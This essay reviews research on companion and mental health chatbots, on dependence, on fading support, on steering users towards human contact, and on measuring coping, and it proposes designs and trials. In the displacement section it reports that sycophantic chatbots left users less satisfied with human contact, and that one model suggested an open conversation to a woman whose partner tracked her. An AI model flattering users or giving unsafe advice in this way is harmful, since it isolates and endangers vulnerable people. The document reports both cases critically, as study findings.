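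A review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, is more sceptical. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the review found the evidence fell short of showing either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Liking a chatbot, using it often or relying on it for reassurance doesn't meet either definition. The review isn't exhaustive and its original search records didn't survive, so it doesn't rule out that some people form such attachments, but a sample of 14 people is too small to establish that they do.

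Scores on dependence questionnaires are also hard to interpret. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some dependence scales may mix up emotional reliance with ordinary practical reliance, and *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* cautions that a high score on its own scale doesn't automatically mean addiction or harm. A bad reaction to losing an agent can be interpreted in two ways. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the reactions to Replika's change as similar to withdrawal, though not as a diagnosable condition, while Hollis interprets Andrea's reaction as grief. The interpretation matters because withdrawal suggests that someone should use the agent less, whereas grief suggests that they have lost something good.

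A designer doesn't have to settle this. Someone can be badly hurt by a loss without meeting the definition of attachment, and a teenager who can't stop chatting at 3 a.m. has a problem whether or not it counts as an addiction. Dolan's questions for recognising problematic use are more useful: has the person lost control over it, does it crowd out the rest of their life, and do they continue despite conflict or harm? Maureen, who talks to her companion for an hour and then goes to bowls on Thursday, would answer no to all three.

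### How sure to be before reducing help

The decision to reduce help is a bet. Let p be the chance that the reduction harms the user, B the benefit if it goes well, and C the cost if it goes badly, with both compared to leaving things as they are. The expected gain is:

(1 − p)B − pC

Reducing help is worthwhile only if this is above zero. Rearranging gives B > p(B + C), so the highest acceptable chance of harm is:

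p* = B ÷ (B + C)

If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, p* is 1 ÷ 10, and the agent should reduce help only if the chance of harm is below 0.10. The last column of the table shows how many similar users in a row would have to go through the same reduction unharmed before a company could be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below p*.

| Cost compared with benefit | Reduce only if p is below | Similar users, all unharmed, needed to be fairly sure |
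|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 5 |
| 4 times | 0.20 | 14 |
| 9 times | 0.10 | 29 |
| 99 times | 0.01 | 299 |

A bad Monday would harm Owen about as much as a good one would help him, so the agent can risk giving him less support. For someone with suicidal thoughts, the harm could be thousands of times greater than the benefit. The threshold for acceptable risk is then so low that no company could show that its agent met it, and nobody should experiment on people in crisis to find out. The formula therefore supports exempting everyone with suicidal thoughts, without any calculation.

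A small, reversible reduction in support is easier to justify than stopping all help because it limits the damage, even though it achieves less. Suppose that stopping all help would bring someone a benefit of 1 and risk a harm of 9. Skipping one session a week, with the option to resume it immediately, might bring a benefit of only 0.2 but risk a harm of only 0.4. The probability of harm below which the reduction is worthwhile would then rise from 0.10 to 0.33.

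For a compulsive user, continuing the chats also does harm, which changes both B and C. If B and C start at 1 and 9, as before, and nightly chats do a teenager 4 units of harm through lost sleep and missed school, stopping them now brings a benefit of 5 if it goes well. If it goes badly, the net harm is only 5, because the harm from the chats ends either way. The threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

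These numbers are invented, and real estimates will be rough. B and C should measure what matters to the user, so B should exclude money that a company saves on shorter conversations. The rule treats a small chance of a disaster as equal to a larger chance of a mild setback if the expected harm is the same. Users may reasonably want to be more careful than that, and the agent should let them.

### Trying a reduction with one person

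Denise, another invented user, is 52 and lives alone. She has had three episodes of depression, has been well for eight months, and talks to an agent most evenings to plan the next day. She may no longer need the agent, or it may be part of what keeps her well. Nobody can tell which from the number of sessions. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* likewise notes that similar amounts of use for companionship can mean casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central way of managing distress.

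The following procedure is a proposal that combines Kelly's recommendations with the threshold rule. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Screen for danger. The agent looks for suicidal thoughts, a recent crisis, a recent bereavement, and the absence of anyone else to turn to. If it finds any of these, it doesn't suggest a reduction. People who are bereaved or isolated can still ask for one themselves. Most agents have no clinician to consult, so this check has to work automatically, with a clear route to human help.
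2. Ask what the agent is for. Denise says that planning gets her out of bed and that the chat afterwards is just pleasant. The agent also asks what she would do on a bad evening without it, and whether she wants to change anything. If she doesn't, the procedure ends here.
3. Make one small reduction. Denise writes her own plan on Tuesdays for a month, and the agent doesn't look at it. She can open the app at any time, including on Tuesdays, and its tone stays the same.
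4. Watch for warning signs that she chose in advance. Before each of her past episodes, Denise woke at four in the morning and stopped opening her post. The agent asks about those two things every week, because "How are you?" is too easy to answer with "fine". She also decides whether her sister should hear from the agent if she goes silent, and the agent contacts nobody without her consent.
5. Restore the help as soon as she asks or a sign appears. She shouldn't have to prove that she needs it. The way back has to be real, since Poonsiriwong's users suffered when they kept trying to recover something they couldn't get back.
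6. Offer maintenance use. If she does well, the agent can ask whether she wants to reduce further, stop, or stay at this level for good.

Maintenance use means continued light use by someone who keeps their gains and still benefits from the contact. Kelly and colleagues go further than most advocates of fading and prefer some long-term access over even the best-planned complete ending. This preference also rests on judgement rather than evidence, but the threshold rule gives a reason for it. Once Denise is down to one evening a week, stopping altogether would make her only slightly more independent, while another episode of depression could set her back months. The last step would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were very small.

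A company could abuse the "maintenance user" label by applying it to every long-standing customer. To prevent that, the label should depend on what the person can do, and it should expire. Every few months the agent can ask Denise whether the contact still helps and whether she has managed some difficult days without it. If she has gone from one evening back to five, she and the agent need to find out why before either decides she should cut back.

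## Directing users towards other people

A designer has to consider how the agent affects a user's contact with other people. If Denise goes from one evening a week with the agent back to five, she may have stopped ringing her sister because the agent is easier to talk to, or she may be using the agent to work up the courage to call her. If she cuts back but spends those evenings worrying alone, she gains little.

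### Asking for help as a coping skill

Asking someone for help is a way of coping, so graduation includes coping with other people's help. Owen deals with the problem by asking a colleague to go through the figures, and with his feelings by ringing her the night before a meeting.

Asking other people for support takes some skill. People have to notice that they need help, choose someone suited to the problem, say whether they want advice or a listener, and cope if that person is busy or says the wrong thing. They also need enough confidence to start the conversation.

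Liu and Ishfaq argue that coping normally involves friends, family and professionals, so designers should judge an agent partly by its effect on those relationships.

### Displacement or preparation

The displacement hypothesis is that contact with AI replaces contact with people. It could do this by taking up time or by meeting a need that would otherwise have led someone to talk to a friend. The preparation hypothesis is that AI makes people more ready for human contact, because they can first calm down, rehearse and work out what to say. Both could be true of the same person at different times.

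A third explanation, which can easily be mistaken for displacement, is that loneliness leads people to use chatbots. Heavy users would then be lonelier than light users even if the chatbots had no effect on them. A study's design determines whether it can separate these explanations.

| Design | What it can show |
|---|---|
| One survey | That two things go together |
| Repeated surveys of the same people | Which tends to change first, though something else may drive both |
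| Random assignment | That the assigned difference caused a difference in results |
| Heavy against light users within a randomised trial | Only that two things go together, because people chose how much to use |

### Evidence that AI displaces people

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use it mainly for companionship. These companionship users had lower well-being than others, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot. The chatbot's companionship didn't appear to make up for having few confidants. Yet across all users,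 more intensive use went with higher well-being, so time spent with the chatbot can't by itself explain the companionship users' lower well-being.

This is a single survey, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish cause. The PhillyVoice headline *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) suggests an effect that the survey couldn't have detected. But when Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, they found that usage didn't directly predict loneliness.

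Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. At least one survey was answered by 2,149 people, and 979 answered all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased that use tended to feel more isolated four months later.

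The second half of this apparent vicious circle, in which chatbot use makes people lonelier, rests on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling more disconnected. So the evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is firmer than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

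A four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, often cited as evidence of harm, varied whether people typed or used a neutral or an engaging voice, and whether they talked about personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Neither factor significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever version they had. This result belongs in the last row of the table, since lonely people may have chatted more. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that every group had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't test whether having one displaces human contact.

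The best causal evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw people in person more often (by 0.18). Two weeks after regaining access, they were still less lonely (by 0.16). Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

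These effects are small, and 42% of the abstainers' comments on their social lives described little or no change. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own contacts. More of the one-day group dropped out (26%, against 14%), which could bias the comparison. More important for Denise, the participants mostly used AI for work and information, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. The experiment therefore supports the idea that AI use displaces small everyday exchanges, but it doesn't show what happens when someone gives up an agent they confide in. The Replika trial, which did test a companion, found no overall effect on loneliness or social health.

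How the agent behaves may matter as much as its presence. *Optimising for Flourishing* describes an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people assigned to more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with seeing people in person and more inclined to return to the chatbot. After a month with a chatbot that always agrees, a user may find it hard work to talk to a sister who sometimes disagrees.

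### Evidence that AI prepares people for others

The strongest evidence for preparation concerns professional help. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) randomly gave half of 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress Mindsurf, an app with a CBT-based conversational agent. Over six months, access raised the share of women who had seen a therapist in the past month by 35%, from roughly 15% to 20%. The gap grew from 3 percentage points after one month to 8 after six. Women with the app also felt less isolated.

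Therapy attendance rose, whereas it should have fallen if the app had been a substitute for therapy. The increase came mainly from women with moderate or severe distress. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that milder symptoms made therapy easier to arrange or more useful. Reduced stigma is a less likely explanation, because the women's own views of mental illness didn't change. However, the women reported their own attendance, and the trial tested the whole app, so it can't isolate the effect of any particular encouragement to seek help. The finding also may not apply to confiding in a relative, which is a different task from booking a therapist.

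### The Flourish trial

The Flourish app is designed partly to encourage users to connect with other people. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, discusses it with them and then suggests an activity, such as doing a breathing exercise, paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports a six-week trial in autumn 2024 with 486 undergraduates at three American institutions. The researchers randomly assigned the students to the app or a waiting list, and asked the app group to use it at least two days a week.

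Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, and slightly faster among students with the app. The app group's sense of belonging rose a little, while it stayed roughly flat among students on the waiting list. The effects were very small, with standardised coefficients of −0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. The app group also reported more positive feelings and slightly more resilience. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change significantly, perhaps because the researchers hadn't selected students who were unwell.

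Several weaknesses make this result hard to rely on. If the app did nothing, differences as large as those in loneliness and belonging would still turn up about 3% or 4% of the time, and the trial tested a dozen outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. As with Therabot, the control group was a waiting list, so attention alone might explain the gains. Two of the six authors work for the company and sit on its board, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises it and holds shares. The other three, who recruited the students and collected the data, declared no conflict of interest. Students reported their own use of the app, and only 43% met the two-day minimum throughout.

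The researchers who studied Sunnie suspect that its social activities helped, but they didn't report how often students did them or compare versions of the app with and without them. The app also rewards activity with badges and streaks, which give students a reason to come back to it as well as to see their friends.

A follow-up trial should be more informative. Veeva's *Study of Student Flourishing* describes a plan to divide 2,500 students into three groups: one gets the app, another gets the app and instructions to invite a friend or relative to join them on it, and the third gets links to other mental health resources. Tundra Space's *A Multi-Institutional Longitudinal Randomized Controlled Trial of Student Well-Being* gives a start date of September 2025 and a planned finish in May 2026. No results appear to be public. The comparison between the two app groups will matter most because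 it isolates the effect of adding a person.

In an older trial, Hopelab's *Understanding How Using Nod Impacts College Students’ Loneliness and Well-being*, 221 new students got the Nod app either immediately or after four weeks. Hopelab reports no benefit for the students as a whole, but some benefits for psychologically vulnerable students, including feeling more supported.

### What an agent can do besides say "talk to someone"

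Liu and Ishfaq asked 17 Americans aged 18 to 25, all with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, to design a chatbot's part in situations such as telling a friend about their mental health or looking for a therapist. Each participant chose two of four situations and sorted cards into what people should do and what the chatbot should do. Their ideas, some of which they already practised, were much more specific than a referral:

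- Rehearse a disclosure. One man told the chatbot how the other person usually reacted to important conversations, then planned his wording and how he would get out if it went badly.
- Supply words. Participants wanted outlines and phrases that they could rewrite, and many disliked the idea of pasting in a finished message. One woman collected facts to show her family that what she was going through was real.
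- Take the heat out first. Some wanted to calm down or question their own part in a quarrel before facing the other person.
- Prepare for an appointment. The chatbot could help find a therapist, list what to raise, and let the user choose which parts of a conversation to share.
- Step back as the user improves. One woman said she was learning by heart the structure the chatbot used for disagreeing with her family, which is the kind of learning that makes this possible.

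These are the wishes and recollections of 17 people, so they can't show that rehearsal leads to better conversations, but designers can test the ideas in them. The ideas also suit fading, since the agent can supply an outline the first time and only ask a question the next.

### How redirection goes wrong

Suppose Denise types at eleven at night that she can't stop crying, and the agent first suggests reaching out to a friend or a professional. She could easily feel sent away, especially if she has already tried both. Stock advice can hurt in other ways. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants had learned to warn the chatbot that suggesting she get some space would make her feel worse. Unless there is immediate danger, the agent should respond to the distress before mentioning anyone else and make clear that the conversation can continue.

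The person a user can most easily turn to may be the wrong one to confide in. One model suggested an open conversation to a woman whose partner was tracking her location. Before helping a user rehearse a disclosure, an agent should ask how the other person tends to react and whether the user has ever been afraid of them. If the user has been afraid, the agent should help them reach a specialist service or someone safer.

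Some users have nobody, and suggesting that they ring a friend only reminds them of it. They need a way to meet people, and the first contact needn't be close. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen peer eased loneliness more than texting a companion chatbot, which did no better than a one-sentence daily journal. The participants were first-semester students, who are unusually open to making friends, so the result may not apply to an 80-year-old widower. Still, it gives an agent a reason to suggest a class or a volunteer shift to someone who can't name anyone they confide in.

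Users can also ask too much of the people close to them, for instance if the agent merely moves Denise's habit of seeking reassurance from the chat to her sister. Liu and Ishfaq stress reciprocity, meaning that care goes in both directions and each person listens to the other. An agent hears only the user's side. One participant went into disputes more confident because ChatGPT had agreed with him, and told the other person they could ask it too. The agent can encourage Denise to ask her sister whether it is a good time to talk and how she is doing.

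The last failure is measuring referrals badly. It is easy to count how often an agent suggests talking to someone, but an agent that adds the suggestion to every reply will score extremely well. Counting clicks on a referral button can instead understate the effect. Only four women in the Mindsurf trial contacted a therapist through the app, yet the increase in attendance implies that about 50 more of the 983 women offered the app saw a therapist in a typical month than would have otherwise.

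### A graded procedure

The steps below are ordered from least to most pressure. They combine the participants' ideas with the precautions above, and nobody has tested the sequence. Denise's sister knows about her earlier episodes of depression but not that she has been waking at four again.

| Step | What the agent does | With Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | Responds to the distress and suggests nobody | She describes the bad nights |
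| Ask | Asks who knows, whether she wants anyone to, and whether that person is safe to tell | She would like her sister to know |
| Prepare | Works out what she wants from the contact and what could go wrong | She wants a call on Sundays, and fears her sister will take over |
| Supply | Offers an outline and leaves the wording to her | She writes two sentences of her own |
| Agree | Helps her choose one small contact and a time | She will text on Wednesday |
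| Follow up | Asks once what happened | Her sister replied a day late, but rang on Sunday |
| Step back | Next time, asks what she plans to say and waits | She texts first and mentions it afterwards |

On many evenings the agent should only listen. Denise can stop at any step, and the agent should be just as kind if she refuses. But if she is in immediate danger, the agent should skip the steps and help her reach a person at once. The same sequence works for a doctor's appointment, with half a page of notes on her sleep as the outline.

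If the contact goes badly, the agent should ask what happened without blaming the other person. Denise's sister, for example, may have been at work. Denise can decide whether to try again or tell someone else. One snub is poor evidence about a relationship, but three may mean that she has chosen the wrong person to contact.

### What to log

A useful record follows each suggestion until something happens or doesn't. With Denise's consent, it would contain:

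- whether the agent made a suggestion, and whether she accepted it;
- whether she tried to make contact, and whether the other person responded;
- whether she felt better or worse afterwards, and whether she would do it again;
- contacts she made without any prompting, which should become a larger share over time;
- any contact that left her frightened or led to a lasting quarrel.

Zhao and colleagues asked people each day how many others they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. An agent could ask the same two questions once a week. *Optimising for Flourishing* warns that someone can see fewer people and lose social skills before feeling lonely, so the questions are worth asking even when a user's loneliness score is low.

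Even a count of real contacts overstates what the agent achieved, since Denise might have rung her sister anyway. For users who aren't at risk and have agreed to it, the company can randomly choose the weeks in which the agent offers help with contacting someone. Suppose users contact a friend or relative about their troubles in 40% of the weeks with an offer and 34% of the weeks without one. The offer then accounts for 6 percentage points, and the other 34 would have happened anyway. If the effects of an offer last, they will also increase contact in weeks without one, and the gap will understate them. The company should therefore also compare groups of users with and without offers over several months.

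The log describes people who never agreed to be in it. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants called the people in her stories person A and person B for that reason. An entry like "Sister, replied, felt better" is enough, because the company doesn't need to know the sister's name or what she said.

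## Measuring whether users can cope without the agent

Denise's log would record that she rang her sister on Sunday, but not whether she coped better that week than she would have in January. Finding that out requires measuring coping itself. When researchers and companies report that users "improved", they may mean any of four things, shown here for Owen in April.

| What improved | How it looks in Owen | Usual instrument | What the instrument misses |
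|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling better now | He is calmer than he was ten minutes ago | Mood ratings, symptom questionnaires | Why he feels better |
| Believing he can cope | He is fairly sure he can handle Monday | Coping Self-Efficacy Scale | Whether he is right |
| Being able to perform a skill | He can answer a frightening thought in writing | Scenario tests, skill questionnaires | Whether he does it in the meeting |
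| Coping in life without the agent | He gets through the meeting with his phone in a drawer | Daily surveys, reports of difficult episodes | Whether he would have managed anyway |

Feeling better, feeling confident and coping can each happen without the others. Owen might feel better because his manager cancelled the meeting, or feel confident because the app is in his pocket. He might also get through the meeting with shaking hands, feel awful afterwards and still have coped.

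### Questionnaires about feelings and confidence

Trials usually measure feelings with two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, which record how often people have had certain symptoms. These are useful for detecting illness but are poor measures of coping. A man caring for his dying mother may cope very well and still report many symptoms, while someone may report few because a relative has just paid off their debts, without having learned any coping skills.

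The best-known measure of people's belief that they can cope is the Coping Self-Efficacy Scale. For each of 26 items, people rate how confident they are that they can do it when life is going badly, from 0 (cannot do at all) to 10 (certain can do). *Peer-Presented Versus Mental Health Service Provider–Presented Mental Health Outreach Programs* gives two examples: finding solutions to one's most difficult problems, and seeing the other person's point of view during a heated argument. *A validity and reliability study of the Coping Self-Efficacy scale* (2006) tested it on 348 HIV-positive men with depressed mood. The scale has three parts, which cover solving problems, stopping unpleasant thoughts and emotions, and getting support from friends and family, so asking for help counts as a way of coping.

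The scale's questions don't specify whether the agent is available, so Owen might picture himself with the app open and give himself an 8 for stopping upsetting thoughts. A designer could ask each question twice, once about how well he copes when he has his phone and once about when he doesn't. If Owen answers 8 with the phone and 4 without it, he still thinks he needs the agent, and the gap should shrink as he learns. Nobody appears to have tested this version.

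### Tests of the skill itself

Having someone reappraise a thought is a better way to find out whether they can do it. In the Ways of Responding test, patients read about upsetting situations and write down how they would answer their own negative thoughts, and trained raters score the answers. *Skill Improvement Through Learning in Therapy (SKILT)* (Bruijniks, Frank and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that uses such measures to study how people with depression learn CBT skills.

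Questionnaires about skills take less effort. *Frequency and change mechanisms of psychotherapy among depressed patients* describes one with 29 questions for patients about their skills over the past two weeks. In the therapist version, therapists rate the patient's ability, how often the patient uses the skills and how independently. An agent's designer needs the rating of independence most. Patients and therapists both answer another questionnaire, which has only eight items. *Does Symptom Linkage Density Predict Outcomes in Cognitive Therapy for Recurrent Depression?* reports that scores on this shorter questionnaire predicted how well people responded to therapy.

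But these questionnaires don't always separate skill from recovery. In *Cognitive-behavioural therapy skill acquisition*, young people's ratings of their own skills rose steadily during the study. They may have learned the skills, or judged themselves more generously as their mood improved. *Do mental health patients learn what their cognitive-behaviour therapists think they do?* cites a review that found the same problem in much of the research on depression. The review also found that researchers often neglected whether people used the skills in everyday life and whether using them helped.

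Bruijniks and colleagues point out that people who acquire CBT skills tend to become less depressed, but nobody has established that the skills cause the improvement. Their trial was designed to test this by having some patients practise a skill while others only discuss their thoughts and behaviour. They also distinguish knowing how a skill works from being able to use it almost automatically, which takes repeated practice. Written tests measure knowledge of a skill more easily than they measure automatic use.

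An agent's designer can make the test harder to pass without real skill by giving Owen a situation he has never discussed with the agent and only a few minutes to write his response, with the app closed. Even then, he will be calmer than he is in front of eight colleagues.

### Reports from daily life

Daily surveys cover recent events, so people don't have to remember a whole month. But they can be a burden. Stress Autism Mate, an app for autistic adults, has users answer questions about their activities and stress four times a day. In Hoeberichts, Roke and colleagues (2024), *The effect of the stress autism mate app on perceived stress*, two of the 36 participants dropped out and said that using the app made them more stressed. Frequent questions can also help people, since noticing stress early is part of coping with it. In both cases, answering the survey may change the stress or coping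 it is meant to measure.

One short survey each evening is probably enough. It could ask:

- What was the hardest moment of the day?
- What did you do about it?
- Who or what helped: nobody, another person, this agent or another chatbot?
- Did you manage to do what you needed to do?

The third question separates users who coped alone or with a colleague from those who switched to ChatGPT, who would otherwise look independent. The last question detects avoidance, such as calling in sick on Monday.

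Asking everyone about their hardest moment also helps capture the times when users coped well. In a survey limited to "serious" distress, users who had learned to cope might leave out a meeting they would once have called serious, so the record would contain only the times when coping failed. Once a month, an interviewer who doesn't know which version of the agent someone uses could go through two or three of these moments in detail. People will still forget things and make themselves look good, but asking what happened next makes it harder for them to claim vaguely that they "handled it."

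### When the agent comes to mind

Therapists hope patients will remember what they learned in therapy when the therapist isn't there. The Therapist Representation Inventory asks patients how they think of their therapist between sessions and after therapy ends. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the inventory for a study of 305 users of Ash, a commercial therapy bot. At the ten-week follow-up, users' ratings averaged 5.5 for the agent "coming to mind" in moments of distress and 5.8 for recalling specific things it had said. Hull and colleagues consider these ratings moderate and comparable with those from psychotherapy.

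Someone who thinks of Ash when upset may have absorbed a lesson or may miss Ash. Graber (2021) explains in *Clients’ Internal Representations of their Psychotherapists Across Different Treatment Modalities* that one score on the original questionnaire combines statements about working on a problem with the therapist in mind and statements about missing the therapist. Someone can therefore get a high score for either reason.

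Research on therapy supports both interpretations. In one study that Graber reviews, patients pictured their therapists most vividly under stress, and those who used these images to continue the work of therapy felt they had benefited more. In another, patients who could picture their therapist vividly were less resentful when the therapist took a break. But Graber also quotes two researchers who argue that someone who still depends on this inner dialogue hasn't strictly finished therapy. For *Clients' Internal Representations of Their Therapists*, Knox, Goldberg and colleagues interviewed 13 people in long-term therapy about these images. Graber reports that the images arose when people thought about sessions or felt distressed. Users who think of an agent when distressed are therefore responding much as therapy patients do, but this doesn't establish whether they can manage without it.

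The researcher should then ask what the person did next. Owen has learned something if he remembers the agent's advice to find his place on the sheet and does so, but if he only wishes he could ask the agent, he is waiting for help. The researcher should score these two responses separately and see which becomes more common over time.

### Trials that measured self-efficacy

Few chatbot trials have measured self-efficacy. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials, mostly in people aged 15 to 39, but could combine self-efficacy results from only six. On average, the chatbots raised self-efficacy by 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.41, which is compatible with a small loss, no effect or a moderate gain.

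The six trials' results also varied much more than chance would explain. Some trials measured general self-efficacy, while others measured confidence in dealing with worries about body image or in managing one's own health. None of these is quite the same as coping self-efficacy. Because the measures differ so much, a designer can't learn much about a particular agent from the average result.

By comparison, distress fell by 0.35 standard deviations across 21 trials. The self-efficacy estimate is too uncertain to show that chatbots relieve distress without making people more confident. The distress finding is also limited, because Feng and colleagues judged 25 of the 31 trials to be at high risk of bias and chatbots had no significant advantage over active alternatives. Only three of the reviewed trials tested chatbots that generated their own replies, so the review provides little evidence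 about current language models.

A newer trial, *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025), shows more clearly what can improve while confidence doesn't. It randomly assigned 285 people in Hong Kong to a set of chatbots or a waiting list. Each day for ten days, the chatbot group had a 10- to 15-minute conversation on a new topic, such as anger or loneliness, and chose their replies from a menu.

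After ten days, participants knew more about mental health than the waiting-list group and were more inclined to use online self-care, but both advantages had gone by the one-month follow-up. They were not significantly more confident at either point that they could reduce their stress or keep a positive attitude. Bandura's theory offers a plausible explanation, since a short lesson on each topic gives people little chance to succeed at anything difficult.

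The trial is inconclusive because 27% of the chatbot group had dropped out by the follow-up, compared with 9% of the waiting-list group. Those who dropped out had been more depressed and anxious at the start.

### Why one experiment found a very large effect

*Empathy on Demand* reports a gain in coping self-efficacy about eight times as large as Feng's average. Its participants imagined that a stranger had sent them an abusive comment on social media. They read three replies to their request for support, one from GPT-4o, one from a mental health professional and one from an untrained person. They rated their ability to cope on a seven-point scale at 5.45 after GPT-4o's reply and 3.83 after the professional's, a difference of 1.15 standard deviations.

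This doesn't conflict with the weak results from the trials, because the experiment measured something else. The researchers took its questions from the Coping Self-Efficacy Scale but reworded them to begin with phrases such as "This response helps me". People who agreed that a reply helped them make a plan were judging the reply as well as themselves, and they didn't have to carry out the plan.

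The comparisons also differ. The experiment compared GPT-4o's replies with short written replies from humans, whereas Tong's trial compared having chatbots with not having them. One reply can be much better than another and still leave someone no more capable a month later. People's opinions of a message also vary on a different scale from their confidence in themselves, so subtracting 0.14 from 1.15 gives a meaningless number.

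Owen could rate the agent's plan for Monday at 6 out of 7 on Sunday evening and be no more confident in June. His confidence may grow if he tries the plan and it works, but the good rating won't help him if he freezes again. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a language model can make coping seem more possible to someone who has just read its reply. The trials test whether that feeling lasts, and so far they have produced little evidence that it does.

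### A year with Rosie

*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a longer trial, published in December 2026, that randomly assigned 400 pregnant women and new parents from racial and ethnic minority groups to either Rosie, a maternal health chatbot, or a monthly children's book club. After 12 months, the groups differed by only 0.10 points on the anxiety questionnaire and 0.23 on the depression questionnaire. They also didn't differ significantly in emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, use of effective contraception or sleep. These results might look like stronger evidence against the whole idea of support agents that teach coping skills.

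The trial was a good test of whether access to Rosie improves new parents' mental health, because it lasted a year and gave the control group an activity too. But most participants were well at the start. Their median scores were 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression, and mild symptoms usually start at 5, so there was little room for improvement. The trial could have missed a small benefit, and the control group's optional contact with study staff may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

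The Rosie trial didn't test an agent that teaches coping skills and then fades. University of Maryland's *pocket sized support for new parents* describes Rosie as a source of health information on subjects such as medication doses, breastfeeding and sleep. The outcomes Gallagher lists don't include coping self-efficacy, and the trial had no planned period without the chatbot. Participants also earned 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45, which rewarded them for using the chatbot more rather than encouraging them to need it less. The result is a reason not to assume that any helpful chatbot will improve mood, but it isn't evidence for or against fading.

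### Four weeks without the app

The study of the app Stress Autism Mate is a small but useful precedent for testing people without the help they had been using. Thirty-four autistic adults completed four weeks of their ordinary treatment, four weeks with the app and four weeks after deleting it. At the start and after each period, they filled in a version of the Coping Self-Efficacy Scale scored from 0 to 130.

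Their average score barely changed in the first four weeks, from 53.6 to 54.0. It rose to 61.4 after they used the app and was still 60.6 after four weeks without it, which is consistent with people having learned something that lasted. Confidence in getting support from others held up, but the gain in solving problems shrank and was no longer significant.

But every group got the app at some point, and all the participants were in treatment throughout, so some might have improved without the app. Hoeberichts and colleagues also left out of their analysis the two people who found the app stressful. The app gave advice based on stress surveys and wasn't a conversational agent, so the study's design is more useful here than its result.

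Some chatbot trials have also followed people after treatment. The Kai.ai trial reassessed students three months later, but ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes follow-up of their symptoms rather than their coping. In Hull's study of Ash, mood improvements lasted to week 10 even though only 43% of participants held a session in weeks 7 to 10. That is encouraging, but the people who stopped did so by choice, and the study had no comparison group.

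### A trial with a planned pause

A decisive trial would randomly assign users to either a fading agent, which gradually leaves more of the work to the user, or a steady agent, which keeps offering the same amount of help. Both agents should use the same language model, teach the same skills and be equally warm and available. After ten weeks, the researchers would randomly assign half of each group to four weeks without an agent and let the other half keep theirs.

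This creates four groups:

| | Keeps the agent in weeks 11–14 | Pauses in weeks 11–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Fading agent | Help stays available | Tests coping after fading |
| Steady agent | Help stays available | Tests coping without fading |

The most important comparison is between the two groups who pause. Comparing everyone at week 10 wouldn't be enough, because Owen could still be relying on the steady agent to cope. The groups who keep their agents show how people would have done over the same weeks without a pause.

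The trial shouldn't include anyone who could be in danger if they lost support, such as people with suicidal thoughts, a recent bereavement or nobody else to turn to, so its results won't apply to them. Participants should know about the possible pause before they join, get a reminder two weeks before it and keep a copy of their coping plan.

While the ordinary agent is closed during the pause, participants should have a button that connects them to a trained person at any hour. Anyone could end their pause immediately without losing their payment or their place in the trial. Someone independent of the company should watch for harm and be able to stop the study. If Owen asks for the agent back on the second Monday, the researchers should restore it, record why he asked and continue to survey him. They should also keep him in the results, because his request is evidence about whether users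 can cope without the agent.

The main outcome should be how well people handle the hardest moment of each week, rated by interviewers who don't know which agent each person used. The researchers can also measure people's symptoms, confidence in their ability to cope, performance on a new scenario and contact with others. They should take these measurements at the start, before and after the pause, and six months later. By then everyone would have had access again for months, so the last measurement would show whether the gains lasted in normal use.

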